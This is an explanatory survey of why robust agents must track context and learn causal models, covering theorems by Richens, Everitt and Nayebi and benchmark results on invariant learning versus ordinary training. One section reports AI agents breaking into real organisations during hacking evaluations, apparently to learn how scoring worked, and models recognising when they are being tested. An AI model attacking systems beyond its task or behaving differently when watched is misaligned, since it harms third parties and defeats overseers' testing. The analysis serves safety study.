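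In 2021 Ashish Kumar and colleagues trained two networks in simulation for a four-legged robot. One controls the legs, and the other estimates conditions such as friction and load from the robot's most recent movements. The estimate is a short list of numbers that need not match any physical quantity exactly, as long as it is useful for walking.

Both systems can represent their surroundings only in terms of what varied in the simulator. If friction and load varied but the joints never came loose, the network has to represent a loose joint as some combination of friction and load. This is sometimes good enough, because both call for similar corrections. OpenAI's hand could still handle the cube with a rubber glove on or with two fingers tied together, neither of which had occurred in training. But it was unreliable, solving the cube in only 20% of attempts from the hardest starting positions.

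### Why a successful agent must track the regime

These systems came to represent their context because doing so helped them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that under certain conditions an agent cannot do well without tracking its context.

Suppose an agent has spent some time in either the sunny or the cloudy town, and now has to bet on whether a person in shorts will buy ice cream. The best bet is yes in the sunny town and no in the cloudy one, and each wins 74% of the time. An agent whose memory is the same in both towns must bet the same way in both, so on average it wins only half of its bets. Its regret, the share of achievable success that it loses, is 1 − 0.5/0.74, or 32%.

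Nayebi's corollary generalises this. It considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation but come from different regimes, which are hidden conditions like the two towns. A bet separates the two histories if the outcome has a probability of at least 1/2 + γ after one of them and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. If we draw a pair and a bet at random, then

P(the bet separates the pair and the memory does not) ≤ 2 × average regret / c(γ)

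c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

For the two towns, γ is 0.24 and c(γ) is about 0.65. An agent with 5% average regret can confuse the regimes in at most 15% of cases where it matters, and this limit shrinks to zero as regret approaches zero.

The agent does not have to be optimal and may choose at random, but its regret has to be low on average over the same pairs and bets that the conclusion covers. The corollary therefore does not apply to regimes on which nobody has tested the agent. It also covers only differences that reverse the best bet. If people in shorts bought ice cream 95% of the time in one town and 55% in the other, "yes" would be the best bet in both, and the agent would not need to tell them apart.

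The conclusion also doesn't establish that the agent models the context. The agent's memory must differ between regimes, but it could differ just by storing a complete record of everything it has observed, which is hardly a model. Nayebi uses moods, which influence many decisions at once, as an analogy for lasting internal variables that track the regime, and makes clear that the claim is about how such agents are organised, not what they feel.

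### Mistaking a real setting for a test

Whether an agent is in a test or in real use is also a hidden context. A security exercise may require the agent to break into a computer, which could be a crime anywhere else, and the screen looks the same in both cases. If developers reward an agent for acting differently in the two settings, they also reward it for learning to tell them apart.

Language models have some ability to infer which context they are in. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This is a problem for anyone who relies on tests, because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in real use.

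The opposite mistake can do direct harm. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI case and found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

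If METR is right, the OpenAI agents correctly identified that they were in an evaluation, but that does not settle whether they thought Hugging Face was part of it. An agent may attack a real company because it wrongly infers that the company is part of the exercise, or it may recognise that the company is real and attack it anyway to get a better score. Better inference of context would help only in the first case.

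Even an agent that infers the context well should be careful about acting on the inference. If completing an exercise earns 1 point and attacking a real company loses 1,000, the agent should go ahead only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the target is not real. Few of the systems described above come close to that certainty in an unfamiliar setting.

Designers can make the agent's behaviour depend less on inferring its context. An agent that follows an instruction to touch only the systems named in the task will behave the same way in a test and in real use, so it does not need to know which it is in. The instruction fails only if somebody names a real system in the task by mistake.

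## What has been proved about robust agents and causal models

Several theorems, including the result about regimes in the previous section, assume that an agent performs well and derive something the agent must know. The theorems that matter most for distribution shift are about causes, and the idea behind them is more than fifty years old.

### Early results from control theory

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The theorem they proved is much weaker than the title suggests. According to Richens and Everitt, it establishes only that some optimal regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. A regulator that ignores the state altogether also meets this condition. For example, if a water tank stays at the right level as long as a valve is shut, a device that permanently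 holds the valve shut is an optimal regulator and, in Conant and Ashby's sense, a model of the tank.

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, is more precise but narrower. It applies to linear control systems that have to cancel a disturbance exactly. For example, a cruise control can hold a car at exactly its set speed on any constant slope only if it adds up its past errors. The running total acts as a model of a constant disturbance. We can infer little from the principle about what a doctor or a medical AI system has to know when conditions change.

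### What Richens and Everitt proved

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis or a prediction. The environment consists of variables that influence one another, each with finitely many possible values. The agent observes some of them, or none, and tries to get a high utility, which is a numerical score. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision rule. The theorems rest on these assumptions:

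- The agent's decision does not change any variable that affects its utility. A weather forecaster meets this condition, but a robot that moves furniture does not.
- No single decision rule is best under every possible distribution of the variables.
- The variables include every common cause of any two of them. The agent does not have to observe these common causes or know that they exist.
- The agent has to cope with all local interventions on all the variables, and with all mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as "set it to 1" or "swap 0 and 1". A mixture picks one of several interventions at random, with given probabilities.
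- Someone tells the agent which intervention or mixture has occurred.
- The agent's regret is at most δ after every one of these shifts.

Under these conditions, an outsider who knows the variables and the utility function can work out a causal model from the agent's decisions. If δ is zero, the model is exact and includes every variable that influences the utility, directly or through others. If δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The method may then miss weak causal links, but it never adds a link that does not exist.

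Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can calculate the best decision after any of these shifts, and a slightly wrong model leads to slightly worse decisions. Learning to cope with every shift therefore requires the same information as learning the causal model.

The theorems hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require a precise coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of the outcome but not its average, when the decision depends only on the average.

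Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor has to judge which patients are most at risk, without first making random decisions to see what happens. To do this well after any such change, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The same applies to a medical AI system doing the same job.

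Two of the assumptions are more restrictive than they may seem. Mixtures of interventions can produce any distribution over the variables, so the agent has to be ready for every possible distribution. The second assumption fails if the agent can observe everything its utility depends on, because the best decision is then the same under every distribution. This situation suited Brooks's robots, so the theorems do not imply that a robot needs causal knowledge to avoid a chair it can see.

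### How choices reveal causes

A small example shows how the proof works. X and Y are each 0 or 1, and an agent has to guess Y without seeing either, scoring one point if it is right. In its training data, X is 1 half of the time. Y is 1 in 40% of the cases with X = 1 and in 20% of those with X = 0, so it is 1 in 30% of all cases. A graph in which X causes Y fits these data exactly as well as a graph in which Y causes X.

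Now someone changes the environment. With probability q they force Y to be 1, and otherwise they set X to x and leave Y alone. They tell the agent q and x. The agent should guess 0 if Y is probably 0, and 1 if Y is probably 1, so its guess switches where

q + (1 − q) P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = 0.5

If X causes Y, the probability in this formula is 0.4 for x = 1 and 0.2 for x = 0. If Y causes X, setting X does not affect Y, so the probability stays at 0.3.

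| Causal direction | Switch when x = 1 | Switch when x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | q = 0.17 | q = 0.375 |
| Y causes X | q = 0.29 | q = 0.29 |

An outsider can watch the agent's guesses as q varies, find the switching point and solve the equation for the unknown probability. A switch at 0.375, for example, gives (0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2. (If Y is usually 1 after X is set, the same method works by forcing Y to be 0 instead.)

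If the switching point moves when x changes, X causes Y. Otherwise X does not cause Y, but the outsider cannot tell from the guesses alone whether Y causes X, because the theorem covers only variables that influence the score, and X then does not. To conclude by elimination that Y causes X, the outsider also needs to know that X and Y are correlated in the training data and that nothing else affects both.

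The general proof works backwards from the variables that affect the utility directly. To find out what influences one of them, the outsider sets all the other variables to fixed values, then changes them one at a time. The outsider then investigates each cause in the same way. At each step only one probability is unknown, and a switching point determines it.

This works even for variables nobody can observe. Richens and Everitt imagine two diseases that treatments can cure but no test can detect. A doctor decides which patients get a painkiller that helps more with one disease than the other. An outsider could learn whether one disease causes the other by curing the first and watching how the doctor's prescriptions change.

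Part of the proof also requires hiding some of the agent's observations. Richens and Everitt count this as a local intervention, but the forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* disputes that. Fixing a thermometer's reading at 20 degrees hides the temperature from the agent, but it also affects anything else that responds to the reading, such as a heater. If the objection is right, the theorem is not refuted, but it needs the slightly stronger assumption that the agent also performs well when some of its inputs are missing.

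### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent has zero regret, so it matters how quickly the conclusion weakens as regret grows. Suppose that X causes Y in the example, but the agent ignores X and always switches at the same q. Its best switching point is q = 0.29. At that point, Y is 1 with a probability of 57% if x = 1 and 43% if x = 0, but the agent guesses the same in both cases. In one of them it is right 43% of the time when it could have been right 57% of the time, a regret of 14 percentage points. An agent with fixed switching points must therefore take X into account to keep its regret below 14 points after every shift.

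If X had a much smaller effect, with probabilities of 0.31 and 0.29 instead of 0.4 and 0.2, ignoring it would cause a regret of at most 1.4 points. An agent with a regret of 2 points might then have missed the connection completely.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, a choice between two decisions, and a random causal direction. They calculated the optimal decisions and simulated an imperfect agent that chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the method found the correct direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

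So the method tolerates fairly large errors, at least with two variables. But the simulation involved no trained system. It tested whether an outsider can recover the causal direction from an agent known to cope with every shift. It does not show that training produces such agents.

### What the training data must contain

The theorems also limit what a learning algorithm can achieve. Suppose an algorithm takes training data and produces a good decision rule for every shift. The theorems imply that an outsider could work out the causal model from these rules. But the algorithm made the rules from the training data and its built-in assumptions, so the data and assumptions must already have been enough to determine the causal model.

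The training data in the example are not enough to tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and more examples from the same distribution would not help. If the algorithm wrongly assumes that Y causes X, it loses up to 14 percentage points, as above. If it wrongly assumes that X causes Y, it will switch at 0.17 when x = 1. Y is still 0 with a probability of 58% there, so the algorithm loses 17 points.

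This means that no method that learns only by observing a single distribution can guarantee low regret after every shift, unless it adds assumptions about how the data arose. For example, assuming that the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise is often enough to identify which variable is the cause.

Unlabelled data from the new conditions can also help. Suppose someone forces Y to be 1. The proportion of cases with X = 1 rises from 50% to 67% if Y causes X, but stays at 50% if X causes Y. A system that has the information that somebody changed Y can therefore use the new values of X alone to distinguish the two graphs. An agent that can run its own experiments can distinguish them even more directly.

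Training in many environments rewards a system for learning the causal model, but Richens and Everitt caution that this incentive is not sufficient. If the training data do not identify the model, no amount of optimisation will recover it. The theorems rule out only a guarantee that such a system will perform well under distribution shift. It may still do well on the shifts that happen to occur, or its assumptions may turn out to be correct.

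### Does telling the agent what changed give too much away?

The theorem covers agents that are given a description of the shift. Richens and Everitt argue that it is still relevant to real agents, which may not be given one, because coping with a known shift is easier than coping with an unknown one. An agent that doesn't need the description can ignore it, so any knowledge necessary in the easier case is also necessary in the harder one.

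This reply is correct, but it applies only to agents that succeed without being told. In the example, an agent that sees nothing and does not know x cannot succeed, because at q = 0.29 it should guess 1 if someone has set X to 1 and 0 if someone has set X to 0. For unknown shifts, the theorem is therefore informative only when the agent's observations reveal enough about what has changed. Inferring the context is an additional task, which the theorem assumes has been done.

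Whether an agent needs a causal model also depends on what information it receives about the shift. The description "someone has set X to 1" is useless to an agent that does not know what X does. If the agent were instead told that Y is now 1 with a probability of 57%, it could make the best guess without knowing any causes. It could also estimate that probability from a few thousand labelled examples collected after the shift. The theorem describes what an agent must know to do well immediately. An agent with the time and data to relearn everything in each new environment needs no causal model beforehand.

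*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how an agent might use a causal model when nobody tells it what has changed. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem where the agent can't see the full state of its environment.) The planner treats possible shifts as interventions on the model and assigns probabilities to combinations of states and shifts. The paper proves that, for plans of limited length, the mathematical structure that standard planning methods rely on still holds. Planning under an unknown shift is therefore a version of a familiar problem, although the paper assumes that the planner already has the causal model.

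### Is it the agent that has the model?

In the proof, an outsider varies q, finds the switching points and solves the equations, while the agent only makes guesses. In the example, the agent could consist of two lines: "if x = 1, guess 1 when q is above 0.17" and "if x = 0, guess 1 when q is above 0.375". These lines contain the relevant causal information, but nothing in them looks like a graph.

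Richens and Everitt write that such an agent "must have learned" a causal model. More precisely, they claim that its decision rule is informationally equivalent to one. This equivalence concerns the agent's behaviour, and the proof does not show that anything inside the agent represents the causes or that the agent reasons about them.

There is still a practical reason to expect more than the theorem proves. Suppose there are ten variables that can each be 0 or 1, and someone can leave each one alone, swap its values, set it to 0 or set it to 1. That makes more than a million combinations, not counting mixtures of them. If each variable has at most two direct causes, a causal model needs no more than 40 probabilities to cover them all. A system of limited size that handles every combination therefore probably uses some compact summary of how the variables interact. But this is an argument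 about efficiency, and the theorem doesn't show what the summary looks like.

The outsider also has to know that the agent performs well, because the same calculation applied to an incompetent agent would produce a false model. Older theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's from 1954, derived beliefs from consistent choices. But as Richens and colleagues point out, the beliefs derived by Savage's theorem do not have to be true. In the newer theorems, the limit on regret connects the recovered model to the real environment.

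Richens and Everitt hope that engineers will eventually extract understandable causal models from capable systems. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately but has not improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. Their method would be hard to apply there, because scientists would already need to know a good deal about folding to identify the variables that matter, describe interventions on each of them to the system, and be sure that it performs well under all of them.

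### Agents that affect their environment

The theorems so far assume that an agent's decisions don't change the variables that determine its success. This excludes a factory robot that moves tools and transforms products. Richens and Everitt thought the assumption mainly simplified their proofs, while *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* called it "pretty major". One reason it could matter is that a change in the robot's choices may reflect what it expects its own actions to do, as well as how the other variables influence one another.

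In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that the main conclusion also holds for such agents. Their algorithm recovers causal knowledge from optimal policies and can use causal facts that the outsider already knows. They also apply it to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of its environment.

Their results extend to several agents in one environment. Under certain conditions, observing one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best behaviour for the others. This supports Richens and Everitt's view that the restriction was not essential. However, the algorithm relies on optimal policies, which real robots do not have.

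### Many goals instead of many shifts

One can also keep the environment fixed and give the agent new goals. Richens and colleagues study agents in an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes in a given state never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ limits how much worse it does than the best possible agent: if the best agent achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one achieves it at least 72% of the time.

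They prove that an outsider can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method again relies on finding where a choice switches. Nayebi describes a suitable kind of goal, in which the agent must bet, before trying an action n times, on whether it will succeed at most k times or more than k times. If a robot's gripper succeeds 70% of the time and the robot must try 100 times, a competent robot bets on "more than k" when k is 50 and on "at most k" when k is 90. The bet switches when k is about 70, which shows that the probability of success is about 70%.

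An agent that can handle longer goals must be more precise. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals with 51 sub-goals and 0.03 for goals with 501. The limit is also about 0.03 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, if it can handle about 5,000 sub-goals. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the limit with 51 sub-goals is 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may know nothing about such events.

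Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to these agents. Still, as the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities shrank at about the rate the formula predicts.

Agents that only pursue goals one step away do not need a world model in this sense. An agent choosing between two buttons needs to know only which is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about how large these probabilities are.

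The agent that guesses Y also makes only one decision, but it must handle every value of q. An agent that knew only whether Y was usually 0 or 1 would switch its guess at the wrong value of q. One-step decisions are informative when an agent faces many shifts, much as decisions toward long goals are informative when the environment never changes.

Richens and colleagues also argue that coping with shifts takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. For example, a ship's autopilot might record the barometer reading and the weather every hour, and know how probable each combination is after each choice of course. This is enough to plan for any goal, such as reaching calm water or finding a place where the barometer is high. The autopilot doesn't have to know whether the barometer affects the weather, because almost any set of these probabilities is compatible with causation in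 either direction. But if somebody tampers with the barometer, the autopilot needs to know that this won't change the weather.

An agent with the full causal model can work out the best decisions for a new goal that depends on the same variables. But following a wide range of instructions in a familiar environment shows only that a system has a world model, not that the model is complete enough for the system to cope when the environment changes.

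### Good performance on average

A guarantee for every goal or every shift is hard to obtain because a single complete failure violates it. As in his result about regimes, Nayebi assumes only low average regret over a set of test goals and allows the agent to choose at random.

A wrong choice between two options costs little when they are about equally good, and a lot when one is clearly better. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 75%. An agent that bets against it 30% of the time wins 60% of its bets, when it could have won 75%, so it loses a fifth of its achievable success. If the average loss is small, the agent can rarely be on the wrong side of a clear case. Nayebi turns this into a limit on the average error of the recovered probabilities:

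average error ≤ t(γ)/√n + average regret / c(γ) + a term of order 1/n

t(γ) = √( (1 + 2γ) / (1 − 2γ) )

Here n is the number of attempts in each goal, and a case counts as clear if it is more than γ away from 50%. The function c(γ) is the same as in the result about regimes, and the limit holds for any γ between 0 and 0.5. With γ = 0.25, 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 2%, the first two terms add up to about 0.05.

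The weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. In the theorem for worst-case failure rates, the error shrinks to zero as goals get longer, even if the agent fails often. With an average regret of 2%, Nayebi's limit on the error never falls below 0.02, however long the goals are. The agent might always fail on the same few actions, and then its behaviour would not reveal what those actions do.

Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of their environment. Simple bets are not enough to recover their predictions, because they reveal only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on an outcome, such as rain, and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that wants to win switches to the lottery when its chance exceeds the probability of rain. If the outsider offers K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared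 error is at most

2 × average regret + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.5%, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.11.

All these theorems stop at the second of Pearl's three levels, the effects of interventions. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. They might cure the same half, or each might cure the patients that the other does not. An agent needs to know only the two cure rates to choose well for the next patient, so we cannot tell from its choices whether a patient cured by the first drug would also have recovered with the second. Nayebi proves that, in general, even perfect knowledge of the effects of actions is not enough to answer such questions.

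### Coping with only some shifts

No real system copes with every possible distribution of the variables that matter to it. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that their theorems require robustness to a large set of shifts. They expect one could still recover some causal knowledge from an agent that copes with fewer shifts, but they don't prove how much.

Good performance across a limited set of shifts can show which of two causal models is right only if the models imply different decisions after at least one of those shifts. If they do, and the wrong decision would make performance much worse, an agent that performs well must make the decision that the correct model implies.

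How much knowledge this takes depends more on which shifts are in the set than on how many there are. Suppose that X causes Y in the earlier example, and that the only shifts are setting X to 1 and setting it to 0, without ever forcing Y. The probability that Y is 1 is then 40% or 20%, so guessing 0 is always best. An agent that always guesses 0 has no regret after either shift, and it may know nothing about what X does. If the two shifts are instead mixtures with q = 0.29, one setting X to 1 and the other setting it to 0, the agent has to guess 1 in one case and 0 in the other to have no regret. Doing so after just these two shifts is enough to show that it takes the effect of X into account.

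Whether a system needs to get a causal effect right also depends on the decision it has to make. In the hospital example from the beginning, a system without data on severity predicts that 58% of patients will recover if everyone gets the drug, but the true figure is 70%. If the hospital opens an extra ward only when it expects fewer than half of its patients to recover, both figures lead to the same decision, so the system handles the new policy correctly despite being wrong about the drug's effect. If the threshold is 65% instead, the system will open a ward that isn't needed.

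Nayebi points out that, in general, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. If the hospital tests its system only with the lower threshold, a perfect record is no evidence that the system has modeled what the drug does. The system may then fail when the hospital raises the threshold, even if the patients and the drug stay the same.

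## Whether causal methods beat ordinary training on real shifts

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that copes with a large enough set of shifts must have learned what causes what. Many engineers have tried to build causal ideas into training, but in most careful comparisons on real data, ordinary training did at least as well. Researchers disagree about whether this is because of the causal methods or the datasets.

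"Ordinary training" here means empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools all the training data and looks for the model with the lowest average error, using any inputs that reduce that error.

### Invariant causal prediction

Suppose a system has to predict the temperature of a room from the heater's setting and a thermometer reading. Write X₁ for the warmth the heater supplies, Y for the room's temperature and X₂ for the reading, all in degrees above or below their averages:

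Y = X₁ + draughts

X₂ = Y + measurement error

The draughts have a variance of 1 in every home. In homes with good thermometers, the measurement error also has a variance of 1, and the best prediction of the temperature is 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂. In homes with bad thermometers, the error has a variance of 4, and the best prediction is 0.8 X₁ + 0.2 X₂. If the system uses only the heater, the best prediction is X₁ in every home, because the heater causes the temperature and a worse thermometer doesn't change that relation.

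In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a method, invariant causal prediction (ICP). It takes data from several environments, such as different homes. For every subset of the inputs, it tests whether the probability of Y given that subset is the same in all environments. It then keeps only the inputs found in every subset that passes. If the homes differ in their thermometers and in how much people heat, the only subset that passes is the heater by itself, so ICP keeps the heater and drops the thermometer.

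Everything ICP keeps is very probably a cause of Y, provided that no hidden variable influences both Y and the inputs and that Y arises in the same way in every environment. But ICP can miss real causes. If the homes are all alike, every subset passes, including the empty one, so ICP keeps nothing.

Some inputs that are not causes also have a stable relation to the answer. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. The causes of the cancer predict it equally well in both. One symptom depends on skin tone, so its relation to the cancer changes. Another symptom may have the same relation to the cancer in both populations, and a model that ignored it would lose useful information. Methods like those reviewed in *Causal Feature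 Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) therefore look for any set of inputs that predicts the answer in the same way across environments.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. In images the problem is worse, because a single pixel does not cause anything of interest. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns its own features. Write Φ for the part of the model that turns an input into features, w for the rule that turns features into a prediction, and R_e for the average error in environment e. IRM solves this problem:

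minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: for every training environment e, no other rule w′ gives a lower R_e(w′ ∘ Φ)

The method looks for the features and rule with the lowest total error, provided that no training environment could do better with its own rule on the same features. The heater alone meets this condition, but including the thermometer breaks it, because the best weights differ between homes with good thermometers and homes with bad ones.

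The condition is hard to enforce during training, so in practice researchers replace it with a penalty:

Σ_e ( R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e as one scales the predictions up or down)² )

If making all the predictions in an environment slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error there, the slope is not zero and the penalty is positive. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on the coloured digits from the earlier section on context, where colour predicts the label in training but the opposite label in testing. They reported that IRM classified about 67% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 17% for ordinary training.

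In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed when this fails. In the linear case, if d features have unstable relations to the answer, IRM can still rely on them unless it has more than d training environments. For example, suppose one thermometer has an error variance of 1 in home A and 3 in home B, and a second has 3 in A and 1 in B. The average of the two readings has an error variance of 1 in both homes, so it looks stable. IRM will use it because it halves the error compared with the heater alone. In a third home where both thermometers are bad, the prediction may be worse than if IRM had ignored them.

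Such coincidences become harder to find with more homes. But photographs probably have very many unstable features, and most benchmarks have only a few training environments. The result is worse for more flexible models. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that such a model can satisfy IRM almost perfectly on the training environments and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on data that differ enough from them, which is when IRM was supposed to help.

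### Ordinary training on DomainBed

Domain generalisation is the task of predicting well in an unseen environment. By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for it, but each paper used its own networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven datasets and nine algorithms. One of the datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. A network trains on three of these styles and must then recognise the objects in the fourth.

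Every algorithm has settings that someone must choose, such as λ in IRM. A researcher with labelled sketches can pick the settings that work best on sketches, but an engineer who does not know what the new environment will be cannot tune for it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat an algorithm as incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings, and they compared three such rules. When carefully implemented, ordinary training matched or beat the best specialised methods across all the datasets.

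The same happened on WILDS, a collection of shifts from practical applications, such as tissue slides from new hospitals. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most methods on the WILDS leaderboard do about as well as ordinary training, and that its own method does better on almost all the datasets tested. The gain may be real, but many earlier methods were also reported to do better in the papers that introduced them.

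A related family of methods tries to make the learned features look alike in every environment. Galstyan (2022) concludes in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that this similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for success in a new environment.

### Choosing causal features by hand

An algorithm that looks for causes may do badly because it fails to find them. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by choosing the causes by hand, based on medical and social research. They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about people, in areas such as health, employment and voting. Each dataset was already divided into environments.

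One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the environments. Of the table's 25 features, Nastl and Hardt labelled four as clearly causal, including education and former smoking. Their wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features adds some that may be both cause and effect, such as obesity. They labelled another six, including high blood pressure and heart disease, as consequences of diabetes.

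For each set of features, they trained many kinds of model, about 42,000 in total, and picked the best ones by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, the models using every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new ones. Models using the wider causal set did better than those using the narrow one. In seven tasks, models using only the clearly causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

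In seven tasks, the causal models lost significantly more accuracy in a new environment than the models with all features, although one might expect them to lose less, even if they were less accurate overall. They lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where they again just gave the most common answer. Using consequences of the outcome as features alongside its causes improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had such features.

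Eight tasks had enough training environments to test IRM and four similar methods, and none of them beat an ordinary model that used the arguably causal features. ICP identified a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it, which might be expected because the method is cautious. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reports more success at finding causes with a learner based on invariance. On real data, the learner tended to keep adding causal features as the model grew, while its ordinary counterpart could stop adding them. But the paper also describes a tradeoff between understanding and prediction.

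Nastl and Hardt may have mislabelled some features, so they also tried 500 random subsets for each task. Almost none outperformed the full set. The exceptions all came from a task about predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, and all left out the skill the question tests. That skill is surely a cause of the answer, so these exceptions don't support selecting only causal features.

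### How large a shift has to be

Nastl and Hardt stress that these results do not contradict the theory. The theory guarantees that a model using all of Y's causes and nothing else has the lowest worst-case error when a shift may change the features by any amount but Y still arises from its causes in the same way. The heater example shows how little we can infer from this guarantee about an ordinary case. The table gives the mean squared error in a new home for a model that uses only the heater and for one that learned to weight both inputs equally.

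| Variance of the thermometer's error | Heater only | Heater and thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.5 |

The second model relies on an unstable relation but still does better until the variance has tripled. If thermometers never get that noisy, the causal model loses accuracy to guard against a shift that doesn't happen. Nastl and Hardt also found in their own simulations that causal features do better only after a strong shift.

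Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three datasets where the causal features had underperformed by the most. Many of the non-causal features had nearly the same relation to the outcome in every environment, while the relation varied more for several of the causal features. In the income data, for example, birthplace and race had some of the least stable relations, although Nastl and Hardt had labelled both as causes.

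A cause can have an unstable relation to its effect when other causes are missing from the data. For example, how a person's birthplace affects their income depends on where they work now and which languages they speak. The stable mechanism includes all of these factors, but a table with a column for birthplace contains only some of them. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind causal prediction do not hold in these data, so the tests do not show that causal predictors generalise badly when the assumptions do hold. That is fair, but it is of little practical help to engineers. Nastl and Hardt consulted the research on each task and still ended up with unstable features, and most engineers will not do better.

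Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where the causal model wins:

y = a x + s b r + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the others, and s is 1 in training. When they kept s at 1, the model with all features did better. When they changed it to −1, which reverses the relation between r and y, the model with only x did better. We can work out where the balance tips. If r is a single feature with a variance of 1 and is independent of x, ignoring it adds s²b² to the squared error, while keeping its old weight adds (1 − s)²b². Ignoring r is therefore better only when s is below one half, that is, when the relation has lost more than half its strength. (The formula computes y from r, so r is "non-causal" only in name. What matters in this simulation is that its relation to y is unstable.)

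### Accuracy on the line

Several studies give a second reason to doubt that spurious correlations do much harm in practice. If models relied on them, we would expect some models to do better on familiar data by exploiting them more, and then to do worse on unfamiliar data. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared many models on pairs of familiar and unfamiliar test sets and found that the two accuracies nearly always rose together and, on a suitable scale, lay close to a straight line. This pattern, called "accuracy on the line", suggests that the best way to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data is to improve it on familiar data.

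Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra proposed an explanation for the pattern. They assume that each kind of example appears about as often in both test sets, and that a weaker model rarely gets an example right when a stronger one gets it wrong. The stronger model is then more accurate on both sets. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* that the first assumption means the shift is mild. They trained a more diverse set of models and found real datasets where models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data.

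### Benchmarks that let shortcuts succeed

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model trained on pictures of cows in pastures and camels in deserts. The model may learn to label any animal on green grass a cow. If the test pictures come from another country but also show cows in pastures, this shortcut still works, so the test doesn't show whether the model can recognise a cow on a beach.

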